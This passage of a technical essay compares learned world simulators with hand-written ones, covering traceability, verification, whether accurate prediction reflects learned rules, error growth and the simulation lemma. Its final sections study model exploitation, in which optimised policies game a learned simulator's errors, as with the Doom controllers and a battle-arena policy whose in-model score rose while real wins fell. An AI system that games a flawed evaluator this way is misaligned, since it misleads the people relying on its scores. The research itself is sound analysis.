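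| The position or condition of the agent or camera | 65 | 74 | 24 |
| Sensor data beyond colour images, such as depth | 45 | 113 | 5 |
| A reward or end-of-task signal | 20 | 137 | 6 |
| Named states of other objects, or physical parameters | 6 | 157 | 0 |
| Continued responses to a series of actions | 87 | 56 | 20 |

The fourth row contains six systems, including OrbiSim. Of the other five, TrafficBots and VectorWorld keep typed records of road users, Playable Environments stores each object's position and pose, and PIN-WM and GigaWorld-0 expose physical parameters of objects or robots.

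The low number is partly due to a strict definition. Wang and colleagues excluded depth maps and similar predictions because other software must still work out from them which object is where. The exclusion is reasonable, because a driving test may need exact values, such as a car 12.3 metres ahead travelling at 15.2 metres per second, and an estimate recovered from a picture can differ from whatever the network uses to draw the next one. The audit is weaker evidence about text simulators, since most of the works in it are visual.

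The loss of readable quantities is largely an engineering problem, because designers who choose the important quantities before training can build a model around them. It is harder to fix after training, when the network has already developed an unlabelled latent code. Wang and colleagues suggest training a translator from latent codes to readable facts, but they found no systematic work on such a translator, and its output would still be an estimate.

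The same problem affects editing. In most generated scenes, a user can't turn the third building blue halfway through a run. WorldGen and MagiCity4D, which store buildings as separate objects, allow such changes.

### Tracing an output to a rule

An output is traceable if a person can name the rule and the inputs that produced it. When the hand-written bank program reports a balance of 80 for Account B, a programmer can point to the line that adds the amount to the target's balance, and to the 50 and 30 it added. If the 80 is wrong, the mistake is in that line or in one of those numbers, and the programmer can trace each number in the same way.

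A network also computes its output by definite arithmetic, and an engineer could print every multiplication behind a balance of 50. For a large model, the list would contain billions of operations. No single entry is the rule for transfers, and most of the weights involved also contribute to other answers. A language model can write out reasons before it answers, as *Qwen-AgentWorld* did when it inferred that a web server had never started. But it generates the reasons the same way it generates the answer, and nothing guarantees that the answer follows from them.

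Wang and colleagues raise this problem for latent models in particular, because the operator of a safety-critical system has to understand and check its state, and can't do so from a list of unlabelled numbers. Dividing a simulator into parts helps. If OrbiSim shows a cup in the wrong place, an engineer can look up the cup's position to find out whether the physics module or the drawing network is at fault. A single network trained end to end almost inevitably lacks this kind of check, at least with present methods of interpreting networks.

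### Refusing invalid input

A simulator rejects invalid input if it returns an explicit error for every action outside a declared set and leaves the state unchanged. Programs do this with checks that run before the state changes, such as the bank's check for sufficient funds.

However, a program rejects only the errors its author anticipated. If an agent sends 30 from Account A to an Account C that doesn't exist, the bank program subtracts 30 from A, then stops with an error because C has no balance to add it to. The total is now 120. The program at least stops, whereas a language model imitating the bank could return a normal receipt and invent a balance for C.

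Learned simulators can also reject valid input. In *EnvSimBench*, four models rejected wildlife sightings that the real tool accepted, for reasons that are not in the tool's code.

An ordinary program placed in front of a network can reject unknown accounts and negative amounts, so engineering can restore this part of the guarantee. It is much harder to detect an input that looks valid but lies outside what the network has learned. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) gives the example of a warehouse delivery agent trained mainly in one corridor. Its world model predicts that a rarely used shortcut is safe because the agent has never met the forklifts that drive there. Ordinary training doesn't show where a network's predictions stop being reliable. Hand-written simulators have a milder form of this weakness, since a weather simulator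 will also run in conditions for which nobody has tested its cloud formulas.

### Repairing one rule at a time

A repair is local if it changes the simulator's output only for the inputs that it is meant to fix. If D is the set of those inputs, then for every state and action outside D,

T_new(s, a) = T_old(s, a)

The missing account takes two lines to repair, placed at the start of the bank's code:

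```
if target not in state:
    return "Declined: no such account"
```

If the target is unknown, the program now returns before changing any balance. If the target is known, the new lines do nothing, so the transfer works exactly as before. A reader can confirm this without rerunning the old tests.

In a network, many outputs share the same weights. Suppose a model has one weight, w, and predicts a transfer fee as w times the amount. With w = 0.01, it correctly predicts a fee of 1 on a transfer of 100, but 10 on a transfer of 1,000, where the real fee is 5. Lowering w to 0.005 corrects the second fee but reduces the first to 0.5. A large network has enough weights to represent both fees, but further training on one can still change its prediction of the other. Developers therefore have to retest old behaviour after each repair, and they can test only a sample of it.

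This loss is inherent in changing shared weights, but developers can avoid changing the weights if a program can recognise the inputs in D and send them to a separate rule or a second network. This works for transfers above 1,000, but not for a fault such as "doors sometimes close when the player looks away", because no simple check identifies the affected inputs.

### Hand-written simulators are wrong too

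The strongest objection to this comparison is that a program's guarantees cover its code and not the world. It has five premises:

1. Programs contain bugs. The hand-written bank lost 30 on a transfer to a missing account, just as its learned substitute lost 30 on an ordinary one.
2. Even a program without bugs seldom solves its equations exactly, because of its grid and its rounding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* (2013) notes that such a program doesn't, strictly speaking, solve the original equations, and that a different compiler or computer can change the output.
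3. The equations themselves are incomplete. The simplified formulas for clouds in a weather model, for instance, may contain parameters with no physical meaning.
4. A proof about the code is therefore only a proof about the code. It can show that the simulated bank never loses money, but not that the real bank charges no fee.
5. Users want to know about the world, and only comparison with measurements can tell them whether a simulator matches it.

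If so, the two kinds of simulator are in the same position, and users should choose whichever agrees better with measurements. Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994), in *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences*, defend an even stronger version of the fifth premise. They argue that nobody can verify or validate a model of a natural system, because outside influences always affect such systems and different models can fit the same observations. Agreement with data confirms a model only partially. This standard is stricter than NASA's, which concerns how accurate a model is for its intended use.

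### Locating, bounding and correcting a fault

The first four premises are true, and the fifth is nearly true. But the conclusion ignores that engineers can find many of a program's faults, bound their size and correct them before comparing the program with the world. When the program later disagrees with measurements, fewer possible causes remain.

One method of locating faults, which Jebeile and Ardourel describe in *Verification & Validation of Simulations against Holism*, starts from the answer. To test code for heat in a metal rod, an engineer might pick the temperature u = t·x⁴, which no real rod needs to have, and work out which equation it satisfies:

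∂u/∂t = κ ∂²u/∂x² + x⁴ − 12κt·x²

The engineer adds the last two terms to the code as an artificial heat source and runs it. The exact answer is known, so the engineer can compute the error, which should fall fourfold whenever the grid spacing halves. If it doesn't, there is probably a mistake in the code. The test requires no measurements. It has no direct equivalent for a network that maps starting temperatures straight to later ones, because such a network contains no equation to add the terms to.

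Mathematics can also limit the error. By the Lax theorem, the computed solution of a linear equation on a grid converges to the exact one as the grid gets finer, provided that the error of a single step vanishes and the computed values stay bounded.

The philosopher Eric Winsberg doubts that such methods work for the most ambitious simulations. As Jebeile and Ardourel present his view, scientists can rarely offer a strong mathematical argument that a complex, non-linear model solves its equations, so they show instead that the equations and the numerical methods together give results good enough for their purpose. They then can't tell whether a wrong result comes from the equations or the methods, and even a right result may come from two errors that cancel out. Pronskikh (2019), in *Computer Modeling and Simulation*, adds that complex simulations are generally opaque to the people who use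 them, which makes the source of an error harder to find.

Margaret Morrison, another philosopher, replies that Winsberg exaggerates. She argues that past mistakes don't show that numerical methods are unsound, and that engineers have well-developed techniques for particular kinds of error, though she concedes that the error from using a grid is hard to estimate. Babuška and Oden (2006) take a similar position in *The Reliability of Computer Predictions*. They think it is possible to verify both code and solutions with high confidence, and regard validating the mathematical model as the main bottleneck.

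Jebeile and Ardourel conclude that the answer depends on the field. Engineers in aerospace, defence and security increasingly use formal methods, which prove properties of code mathematically, so they can separate faults in the code from faults in the model. Winsberg's description fits many other simulations. This division is convincing, and it indicates that the most is lost by switching to a learned simulator in the fields that use formal methods.

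The reply to the objection is strongest for software and games, where people wrote the rules of the system being imitated. If a hand-written copy of a booking system behaves wrongly, its programmers can compare it with those rules and correct the faulty line. The reply is weakest for weather and climate. When a forecast is wrong, meteorologists often can't tell how much of the error comes from the cloud formulas, the grid or the starting measurements. Switching to a learned weather model therefore loses less of the ability to trace errors, and new measurements soon reveal the model's mistakes. A weather service thus has good reason to use a learned model if it forecasts better.

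Few other fields get such frequent corrections. Measurements can't make up for missing verification when they are scarce, as for a storm stronger than any on record or an action that no agent has tried. A physical solver may also be wrong in these cases, but its equations for the motion of air don't depend on whether a similar storm has happened before. That may help explain why the physics-based model HRES forecast record-breaking heat, cold and wind better than learned models that beat it on ordinary days.

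## Whether accurate prediction shows that the rules were learned

A learned simulator would need less checking if it had learned the rules of the system it imitates. Some researchers think this already happens. OpenAI titled its 2024 report on the video model Sora "Video Generation Models as World Simulators", and *A Survey* (2025) cites it for the idea that such models could become engines for simulating the physical world. *Can World Simulators Reason?* (2025) says video models learn physical principles from large amounts of video alone. Its example is Google's Veo 3, which can show a basketball bouncing downstairs in a way that obeys gravity and conserves momentum.

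The reasoning behind such claims is that a model trained on data from a system with fixed rules can predict correctly in every situation only if it distinguishes situations exactly as those rules do. On this view, a high score on new test data shows that the model is close to predicting correctly everywhere, so it must also be close to the rules. Since the rules also hold in untested situations, the model should be reliable there, and nobody needs to check separately which rules it learned.

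### Exact and nearly exact prediction

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) proved in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* that if a model predicts the legal next moves perfectly, it has recovered the underlying system. The proof covers systems with a finite number of states, in which each move from a given state leads to one fixed next state. They count a model as having recovered such a system if, after any history, it can generate exactly the sequences of moves that the rules allow. A sequence is legal when each of its moves is legal at the time, so a model that always identifies the legal next moves also gets every longer sequence right.

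The proof doesn't extend to a model that is nearly always right. Vafa and colleagues show this with a version of Connect Four on a board with 7 columns and, say, 1,000 rows. Players drop discs into any column that isn't full until the whole board is full. The state is the number of discs in each column, from 0 to 1,000. Now take a model that ignores the game and gives every column a probability of 1/7 on every turn. It makes a mistake only when a column is full, and the share of states with no full column is

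(1000/1001)⁷ ≈ 0.993

The model therefore offers only legal moves in more than 99% of states, although it has no information about the board. Two nearly empty boards allow the same moves for hundreds of turns, so testing only the next move can't show whether a model distinguishes them.

### Taxi routes through Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues looked for the same weakness in trained networks. They took the pickup and drop-off points of real taxi rides in Manhattan and generated routes between them. Each training example listed the origin, the destination and the compass direction of every move. The training data did not include the map, which has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. They trained one network on shortest routes, another on shortest routes under randomly varied conditions that imitate traffic, and a third on random walks through the city.

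All three networks seemed to perform very well at first. Almost every predicted turn was legal, and 96% to 99% of complete routes were valid. The first network found the shortest route 97% of the time.

Vafa and colleagues then ran two tests on longer continuations. For the same-state test, they compared two routes that reach the same intersection and have the same destination. The earlier turns no longer matter, so the network should allow the same continuations after both. They sampled 30 continuations after the first route and counted a failure if the network gave any turn in them a probability below 1% after the second route.

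The different-state test used pairs of routes that end in different states. For each pair, the researchers listed short sequences of turns that are legal after the first route but not after the second. The score is the share of these sequences that the network also allowed after the first route and ruled out after the second.

They also forced detours by replacing some of the network's turns with random legal ones, always leaving a way to reach the destination.

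| Training routes | Next turn legal | Same-state score | Different-state score | Valid routes, 1% of turns replaced | Valid routes, 10% replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 100% | 0.10 | 0.20 | 69% | 8% |
| Shortest, with traffic | 100% | 0.05 | 0.24 | 52% | 3% |
| Random walks | 100% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | 100% |

The first two networks had learned efficient routes but could rarely recover when a detour took them off one. The detours used ordinary streets in the same city, and only the sequence of turns was unusual.

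Vafa and colleagues also rebuilt the map implied by each network's routes. Their software added a false street only when the real streets couldn't account for a route. The map from the random-walk network contained streets running in impossible directions and flyovers across other streets. Random errors don't explain this, because when they added errors at the same rate to correct routes, the rebuilt map stayed much closer to the real one.

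The random-walk network complicates the argument for both sides. It failed the same-state test half the time and its map was incoherent, yet it completed 97% of its routes when random turns replaced half of its own. The same-state test is strict, since one improbable turn in 30 continuations counts as a failure. A network can evidently fail it and still be robust enough for many uses, especially if its training included a lot of wandering.

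### Board states inside game-playing networks

The best-known evidence that a network can learn the state of its world through prediction comes from Othello, a game in which two players place discs on a board of 64 squares. As Vafa and colleagues recount, Li, Hopkins and others published a study in 2023 of transformers, known as Othello-GPT, that were trained only on lists of moves, without being shown a board. The researchers trained *probes*, small models that try to read a fact, such as what is on a square, from the numbers inside a larger network. The probes recovered the board well. Later studies extended the method, including to a language model that plays chess.

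The tests from the taxi study support this result for one of the two Othello networks. The network trained on synthetic games scored 0.98 on the same-state test and 1.00 on the different-state test. When random legal moves replaced 10% of its own, 97% of its games remained valid. By these measures, it had learned the rules from prediction alone. The network trained on championship games scored 0.00 and 0.27 respectively, and only 5% of its games remained valid when its moves were replaced at the same rate. The two networks had looked similar on the older measures, legal next moves and probes.

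This is probably because good players avoid most legal positions, just as efficient taxi routes contain few of the possible sequences of turns. Synthetic games cover far more of what the rules allow.

A probe can show that a fact is present in a network, but the network might not use it. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) therefore tested how networks apply what they have learned to new tasks. They trained networks to predict Othello moves, then trained them further to output the whole board. The output boards often had wrong squares, but the legal moves on these boards frequently matched those on the true board. The networks had recovered "enough of" the board to find the legal moves. The training objective rewards this, because a disc that doesn't affect which moves are legal has as little effect on the training loss as Account B's balance does when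 no receipt shows it.

### Orbits without a force law

In a physics test from the same study, Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on ten million simulated solar systems, giving it the positions of the planets and the sun at regular intervals. Its predictions for new systems had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 means no error.

The simulated planets obeyed Newton's law of gravitation,

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

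where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. If the network had based its predictions on this law, it should have needed little extra training to output the force. Vafa and colleagues gave it a small sample of true forces and had it estimate the rest. They then used software that searches for a short formula to fit those estimates. For five samples of solar systems, the software found five different formulas, all wrong. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), in which the distance doesn't appear at all. When a comparison model received the true masses, positions and velocities, the same procedure recovered Newton's law every time.

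A planet's own mass hardly affects its path around a much heavier sun, so the network can't infer the mass from positions, which may make the test unfair. Vafa and colleagues partly addressed this by including two true forces from every test system in the extra training, so that only the distance was left to account for within a system. They also repeated the experiment with pairs of bodies of similar mass, and the resulting formula was again wrong.

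Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, trace part of the failure to the network's design. The orbit study had divided each coordinate into 7,000 separate tokens, with no indication that neighbouring tokens stand for neighbouring places. A network that represents position poorly can't calculate r accurately. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates instead and added noise to the past positions during training, much as GameNGen's developers did with frames. They then varied how many past positions the network could use, and probed it for the gravitational force and for the shape of the ellipse that a planet follows according to Kepler's older, purely geometric law.

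| Past positions available | R² for force | R² for ellipse | Long predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 | less accurate |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 | more accurate |

Two positions are enough to work out where a planet is and how fast it is moving, which is all Newton's law needs. A network given only two positions learned to represent the force. A network given a hundred can fit an ellipse through them and continue the curve, a method less sensitive to noise. So the network that predicted better represented the force less precisely. This is strong evidence against using predictive accuracy to rank models by how well they have learned the underlying law.

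The ellipse is a correct rule for a planet circling a single sun. It fails if a second star passes by, but the force law still applies. Liu and colleagues speculate that the network with the force representation would work better in such new situations.

### Moving balls inside and outside the training range

In *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024) tested video models on new situations. They used a simple two-dimensional simulator to make videos of a ball moving at constant speed, two balls colliding, and a ball falling in an arc. They trained the models from scratch on 30,000 to 3 million clips. Each model received the first three frames of a new clip, enough to determine the speed, and generated the rest. Software then measured the balls' velocities from the pixels.

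For the ball at constant speed, a model with 310 million parameters, trained on 3 million clips, had an average velocity error of 0.012 when the ball's size and speed were within the training range. This was close to the 0.010 error that the measuring software alone produced on real clips. Outside the range, the model's error was 0.427, about 35 times as large. A model with 456 million parameters did no better there, and more training data didn't reliably help. As the training set grew a hundredfold, a model with about 90 million parameters had errors of 0.433, 0.328 and 0.358 outside the range. Learned weather models showed a similar weakness on storms stronger than those in their training data.

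Results were much better for new combinations of familiar objects. In a second experiment, each scene contained a red ball and four of eight kinds of object, such as jars, bars and sticks, which fell and hit each other. Kang and colleagues kept 10 of the 70 possible combinations of four objects for testing, and people judged whether the generated videos looked physically abnormal.

| Combinations in training | Training videos | Abnormal, familiar combinations | Abnormal, new combinations |
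|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.6 million | 3% | 67% |
| 30 | 3 million | 3% | 18% |
| 60 | 6 million | 2% | 10% |

Kang and colleagues credit the variety of combinations, though the number of videos grew along with it. They also found that a model can fill some gaps in its training data. When they removed a block of collision speeds from the middle of the training range, errors inside the block stayed about as low as elsewhere. But for a single ball at constant speed, when the gap between slow and fast training examples was wide, the model tended to change medium speeds towards one of the speeds it had seen. It did much better when the gap was narrower.

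The mistakes outside the training range suggest that the models copy the most similar training examples rather than apply laws of motion. One model was trained only on clips of fast balls, half of them mirrored so that some balls moved left. Given a slow ball moving right, it sometimes made the ball reverse direction, probably because a leftward clip was the closest match. Another model had seen only red balls and blue squares. Given a blue ball, it turned the ball into a square straight after the given frames, and the shape changed to match the colour in all 1,400 test cases.

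These were small models trained on plain geometric shapes, so the figures don't transfer directly to commercial systems. A simulator's design can also change the outcome. *Learning 3D-Gaussian Simulators from RGB Videos* (2025) describes a learned simulator that stores the scene as an explicit three-dimensional state. It was trained only on single objects hitting the ground, but it produced realistic collisions between several objects, and its rollouts stayed physically consistent after the researchers removed the ground. A fine-tuned version of Nvidia's video model Cosmos, used for comparison, often left the objects hanging in the air.

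### How current video models score

*PVBench* (Chen, Li and colleagues, October 2026), the newest broad measurement, tested six video models on 600 scene descriptions each. For most of the physical criteria, vision software estimates quantities such as an object's position, size and speed in the generated video, then checks them against physical laws. A language model judges properties that are hard to measure, such as changes of material. The table shows scores out of 100 for four of the models when they worked from text alone.

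| Model | Following the description | Picture quality | Geometry | Materials | Motion and persistence | Mechanics and conservation laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seedance 2.5 | 92.2 | 68.4 | 52.2 | 47.2 | 55.6 | 30.0 |
| MiniMax H3 | 88.0 | 55.4 | 52.6 | 30.8 | 51.5 | 25.3 |
| Wan2.2 | 73.1 | 68.1 | 49.2 | 18.1 | 52.9 | 20.5 |
| Wan2.1 | 64.8 | 63.4 | 50.6 | 16.4 | 55.3 | 24.8 |

Seedance 2.5 has the best score on mechanics and conservation laws, at only 30.0. From Wan2.1 to Wan2.2, the score for following the description rose by about 8 points, while the score for mechanics fell by about 4. Chen and colleagues convert each measurement to a five-point scale using thresholds they set by hand, so a score of 30 doesn't mean that 30% of the videos obey the laws. Errors in the vision software may also lower the scores. Comparisons between models are therefore more informative than the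 absolute scores.

*RigidBench* (Jain and Wu, 2026) tested eight video models against simulations of falling, bouncing and colliding objects, for which the exact paths were known. It gave each model the first frame and a short description of the motion, then compared the objects' paths in three dimensions with the simulated ones. Seedance 2.0 Fast had the smallest average error, but even that was about twice the distance the objects should have moved from start to finish. Part of this error may be unavoidable, because one frame and a short description may not reveal exactly how bouncy an object is. The ranking of the models is more informative, because those whose frames looked most like the reference tended to have larger path errors, with a correlation of 0.89 across the eight models. Wan 2.2 ranked first for visual similarity and Seedance 2.0 Fast ranked last.

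Jain and Wu also probed Wan 2.2 and found that it represents where objects are and whether they touch. When they removed the position information from the network's internal activations, its predictions became much worse than when they removed a comparable amount of other information, so the network does use this part of the physical state. But they found that it represents speed only weakly, and speed is essential for predicting motion.

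A video can also show smooth, believable motion with the wrong physical constant. In *PhysWeep*, Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) requested particular values, such as weaker or stronger gravity, and calculated the value that the generated motion implied. In CogVideoX, an open model, the strength of gravity hardly responded to the request and depended instead on the random seed, with different seeds consistently giving different wrong values. The same method recovered the correct values almost exactly on videos from an ordinary simulator. DynamiCrafter, another open model, made balls bounce almost perfectly whatever bounciness the researchers requested, though only a quarter of its clips within the usual range contained measurable motion. Both are older models, and the plain test scenes are unlike most of their training data.

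Tests in which a language model or a person judges the video tend to give higher scores, but the scores vary widely. *Physics Question Scene Graph* (2026) scores Sora 2 at 0.95 for showing the right objects and 0.69 for physics, and Veo 3 at 0.98 and 0.68. In *Do Joint Audio-Video Generation Models Understand Physics?* (2026), Veo 3.1 scores only 0.216 for physics and Seedance 2.0 scores 0.660. When the prompts described events that break a physical law, Seedance 2.0 scored 0.208 for producing the requested violation, whereas a user of a hand-written simulator can reverse gravity by changing one sign.

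The prompt can also make a model look better at physics than it is. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) points out that an apple in a generated video may fall only because the text said it would. This doesn't seem to explain Seedance 2.0's results, since its physics score changed little when the researchers removed the stated outcome from 195 prompts.

### When approximate rules are enough

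A defender of learned simulators can accept all these results and reply that nobody needs the true rules. Newton's law is an approximation that fails near the speed of light, yet engineers build bridges with it. On this view, a model that has learned part of the rules, or a good substitute for them, is enough for uses within its range.

The experiments support much of this reply. Kang and colleagues' models were accurate within their range, including in some gaps where they had no examples. The network that fitted ellipses predicted orbits better than the one that represented forces. The random-walk network could be useful for navigation despite its strange map.

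But the reply is inconsistent with the original conclusion that no separate check is necessary. Someone has to establish where the range ends and whether the planned use stays inside it, and an average score on data like the training data shows neither. The taxi study also shows that the range depends on the earlier turns in a trip as well as on location. A developer who declared the first network valid for "all of Manhattan" would have been wrong, because the network became unreliable after a driver missed a turn.

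### Tests that separate rules from familiar patterns

A network that has learned the rules and one that has learned only what usually happens give the same answers on ordinary test data. To tell them apart, a tester needs cases where their answers should differ. The two-account bank, with 100 in Account A and 50 in Account B, provides simple examples. Each row below compares two histories, and the tester tries to send 60 from B to A after each one.

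| Test | First history | Second history | Correct result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same state | Send 30 from A to B | Send 10, then 20, from A to B | Accepted after both |
| Different states | Send 30 from A to B | Start B with 20, then send 30 from A to B | Accepted after the first, declined after the second |

In the second row, both histories end with the same receipt, "Transferred. A now holds 70", but B holds 80 in one case and 50 in the other. A network that has learned only how receipts look has no basis for treating the two requests differently. The tester should also choose unusual actions, as in the detour test, because the actions a network usually selects tend to keep it in familiar situations.

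A third kind of test uses numbers outside the training range. If no balance in the training logs exceeded 1,000, the tester can start both accounts with a million and repeat the transfers. *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (Schwoebel, Semenec and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test on three small simulated worlds, with inputs ten times outside the usual range. Programs that a language model wrote and that passed automatic checks answered every question correctly, while a neural network trained on 10,000 steps answered none correctly. The checks don't guarantee such results, because they only confirm that a program runs and preserves its stated invariants. When a weaker language model wrote the programs, all of them passed the checks, but none got all the rules right.

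If a network passes the first two tests on ordinary amounts but fails when the amount is a million, it keeps track of the accounts but hasn't learned a general rule for transfers. It may still simulate small payments well. If it fails the first two tests on ordinary amounts, it can give wrong balances even within its training range, however accurate its receipts are.

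## How errors grow and how optimisers exploit them

A learned simulator that gets each step right 99% of the time has only about a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without an error, since 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37. At 99.9% per step, the chance is about 90% for 100 steps and about 37% for 1,000.

This arithmetic treats errors as independent, and in a rollout they usually aren't. Once the learned bank has lost the 30 that Account B should have received, every later reply that depends on B's balance is likely to be wrong too. Errors then cluster, so for the same average error rate, more than 37% of runs have no errors and the rest have many. Some errors do no harm, for example if nobody uses Account B again. A bigger problem is that developers often measure the 99% by giving the model the true history, which it doesn't have in a rollout.

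*Persistent Robot World Models* (Bardhan, Drozdik and colleagues, 2026) describes the effect in a video model that predicts a robot's next five camera frames from the last six and the planned movements. Within seconds of the start of a rollout, a bowl can dissolve into a blob and the robot's gripper can drift off its commanded path. More training on real recordings doesn't help, because they contain no flawed past frames for the model to learn from.

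Bardhan and colleagues therefore let the model generate up to nine clips in a row, each from its own output. The model then produces 16 alternative continuations of that flawed history. Software compares these with the real recording, and training steers the model towards the better ones. GameNGen's developers added noise to past frames with a similar aim, but here the flaws are the model's own. In a blind comparison, people preferred the retrained model's videos to the original model's 80% of the time, though this doesn't show that errors have stopped growing.

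### The simulation lemma

The simulation lemma, from Kearns and Singh (2002), is the classic result on how much such errors matter when someone uses a simulator to judge a policy. Lobel and Parr (2024) restate and improve it in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*.

Suppose each step gives a reward between 0 and 1. A reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γᵗ, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. The *value* of a policy, V, is its expected total discounted reward. A policy that receives 1 at every step has a value of 1/(1 − γ), which researchers call the *effective horizon*, h. It is 10 steps for γ = 0.9 and 100 for γ = 0.99.

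Let δ be the largest share of probability that the learned model puts on wrong next states, for any state and action. If the model predicts rewards correctly, the lemma limits the difference between a policy's real value, V, and its value in the model, V̂:

|V − V̂| ≤ γδ / (1 − γ)² = δ · h · (h − 1)

The square appears because a mistake can happen at any of roughly h steps, and each mistake can spoil the rewards of roughly h steps after it. With δ = 0.01, the limit is 0.9 for a horizon of 10 steps and 99 for a horizon of 100. No policy can earn more than 100 over the longer horizon, so a limit of 99 is almost useless.

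Lobel and Parr found that the classic formula overcounts at long horizons. It adds δ of new error at every step, even after the simulated run has already parted from the real one, and the errors eventually add up to more than 100% of the probability. They tracked the overlap between the real and predicted distributions of states instead. After t steps, at least (1 − δ)ᵗ of the probability still overlaps. For δ = 0.01 and 100 steps this is the same 37% as before, now without assuming that errors are independent. The resulting limit is

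|V − V̂| ≤ h − h / (1 + (h − 1)δ)

| Effective horizon (also the highest possible value) | Classic limit, δ = 0.01 | Lobel and Parr's limit, δ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.9 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 99 | 49.7 |
| 1,000 | 9,990 | 909 |

No tighter limit holds without extra assumptions, because some models reach this one exactly. In one such case, the real machine earns 1 at every step forever, but the model gives it a 1% chance of breaking down permanently at each step.

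The lemma compares one policy in two worlds. If someone uses the model to search for the best policy and then follows that policy in reality, the loss can be twice as large, because the model may overestimate the value of the chosen policy and underestimate the value of the policy that is really best.

A developer can rarely calculate either limit, because δ is the worst error over all states and actions, and a test set gives only the average error over some of them. The learned bank that never credits the receiving account would have δ = 1, the maximum, even if all its other predictions were perfect, because it puts all its probability on a wrong state after an ordinary transfer.

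### Searching for high scores finds the errors

*Model exploitation* occurs when a policy scores well in a learned simulator because of the simulator's errors but performs badly in reality. *RENEW* (2026) describes how a policy optimised inside an imperfect model can find transitions that the model gets wrong and use them to reach returns that don't carry over.

Optimisers can exploit a model even if its errors average out to zero. Suppose 1,000 policies would each score 50 in reality, and the model's estimates for them scatter around 50 with a standard deviation of 5. The policy with the highest estimate will score about 66 in the model but still 50 in reality. With only 10 policies to choose from, the highest estimate would be about 58. A longer search therefore widens the gap between the chosen policy's estimated and real scores. Training searches harder than picking from a fixed set of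 policies does, because it keeps adjusting the policy in whatever direction raises the estimated score.

Ha and Schmidhuber's *Doom* experiment is the best-known case. The controller's score was the number of time steps it survived, up to 2,100. In early runs, some controllers moved in a way that kept the monsters in the learned game from firing at all. When a fireball did start to form, a controller could sometimes make it vanish by moving in a particular way. These moves don't work in the real game. The controller could also read the world model's internal memory, which made errors easier to find.

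Ha and Schmidhuber made the learned game harder to exploit by making it more random. Their model predicts a range of possible next frames, and a setting called the *temperature* controls how randomly the software picks from that range. At a low temperature, it nearly always picks the most likely frame. They trained a controller at each of five temperatures and then ran each controller 100 times in the real game.

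| Temperature | Average score in the learned game | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |
| Random moves | – | 210 |

The controllers trained at a temperature of 0.10 had nearly perfect scores in the learned game but did no better than random moves in the real one. They had little to exploit, because the monsters in the learned game never fired and any policy would have scored well. Higher temperatures brought the fireballs back and made their paths less predictable, so a trick that worked once was less likely to work again. At 1.30, the learned game was so hard that the controllers learned less.

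Anyone choosing a temperature by the scores in the learned game would have picked 0.10, which gave the worst result in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber could identify 1.15 as the best setting only because they had the real game and could test in it.

*Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality* (2026) describes a similar failure in a much larger learned game, a model of a battle-arena game with ten heroes, in which researchers trained a policy. When they trained the policy further, its real win rate fell to nearly zero within a few updates at every learning rate they tried, while it appeared to improve steadily in the learned game. The policy was learning to stop fighting, so its kills and deaths in the real game fell along with its wins. No measurement inside the learned game revealed this. The model had predicted the right number of tower falls for the games it was trained on, but for the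 policy's own games it predicted 1.79 times the real number.

Such failures can happen without anyone intending harm, but Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020) warn in *MOPO* that bad actors could also exploit the weaknesses of learned models.

### A reversed ranking of two policies

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives model exploitation a precise definition. Let J(π) be the value of a policy π in reality and Ĵ(π) its value in the learned model. The model is exploitable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

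J(π) > J(π′) and Ĵ(π′) > Ĵ(π)

The policy that is better in reality scores worse in the model. The definition depends only on this order, not on how far each estimate is from the truth. A model that doubled every value would be very inaccurate but still safe to optimise in, because the order of the policies would stay the same.

Suppose a bank holds 100 in Account A and 50 in Account B. An agent must pay a bill of 60 from Account B, and earns 1 point for paying the full amount or 0.5 for a part payment of 50.

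| Policy | Points in the real bank | Points in the learned bank |
|---|---|---|
| Move 30 from A to B, then pay 60 | 1 | 0 (declined) |
| Pay 50 at once | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Training in the learned bank would teach the agent to make the part payment.

By the main theorem, such reversals are unavoidable in any set of policies that contains an open subset, meaning at least one policy together with every policy whose action probabilities differ from its own by small enough amounts. The theorem assumes a finite number of states and actions, with every state reachable. It also assumes that the model and reality each give different values to at least some of the policies, and that they don't rank all the policies identically.

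The last assumption does not make the theorem circular, because two orderings can differ without reversing any pair. A model might rate two policies as equal when one is really better. Optimising in such a model would miss improvements, but the model would never rank the worse policy higher. The theorem rules this out for rich sets, where a model whose ordering differs at all from the true one must reverse some pair.

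The proof compares the direction of change in a policy's action probabilities that most steeply increases its real value with the direction that most steeply increases its value in the model. If the two directions differ at some policy, a small change can raise one value and lower the other, and the policies before and after that change form a reversed pair. If the directions agree everywhere in the open subset, the proof shows that they agree for all policies, so the two orderings are identical.

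The theorem still applies when only good policies are considered, if these are all the policies within any fixed distance of the best one. It does not apply to a short list of candidates, which contains no open subset. Reversals are not inevitable in that case, though the paper found no simple condition that rules them out.

### A safe horizon

Many reversals are too small to matter, so *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* also defines exploitability with a tolerance, ε. A model is ε-exploitable if one policy is better than another by more than ε in reality but worse by more than ε in the model.

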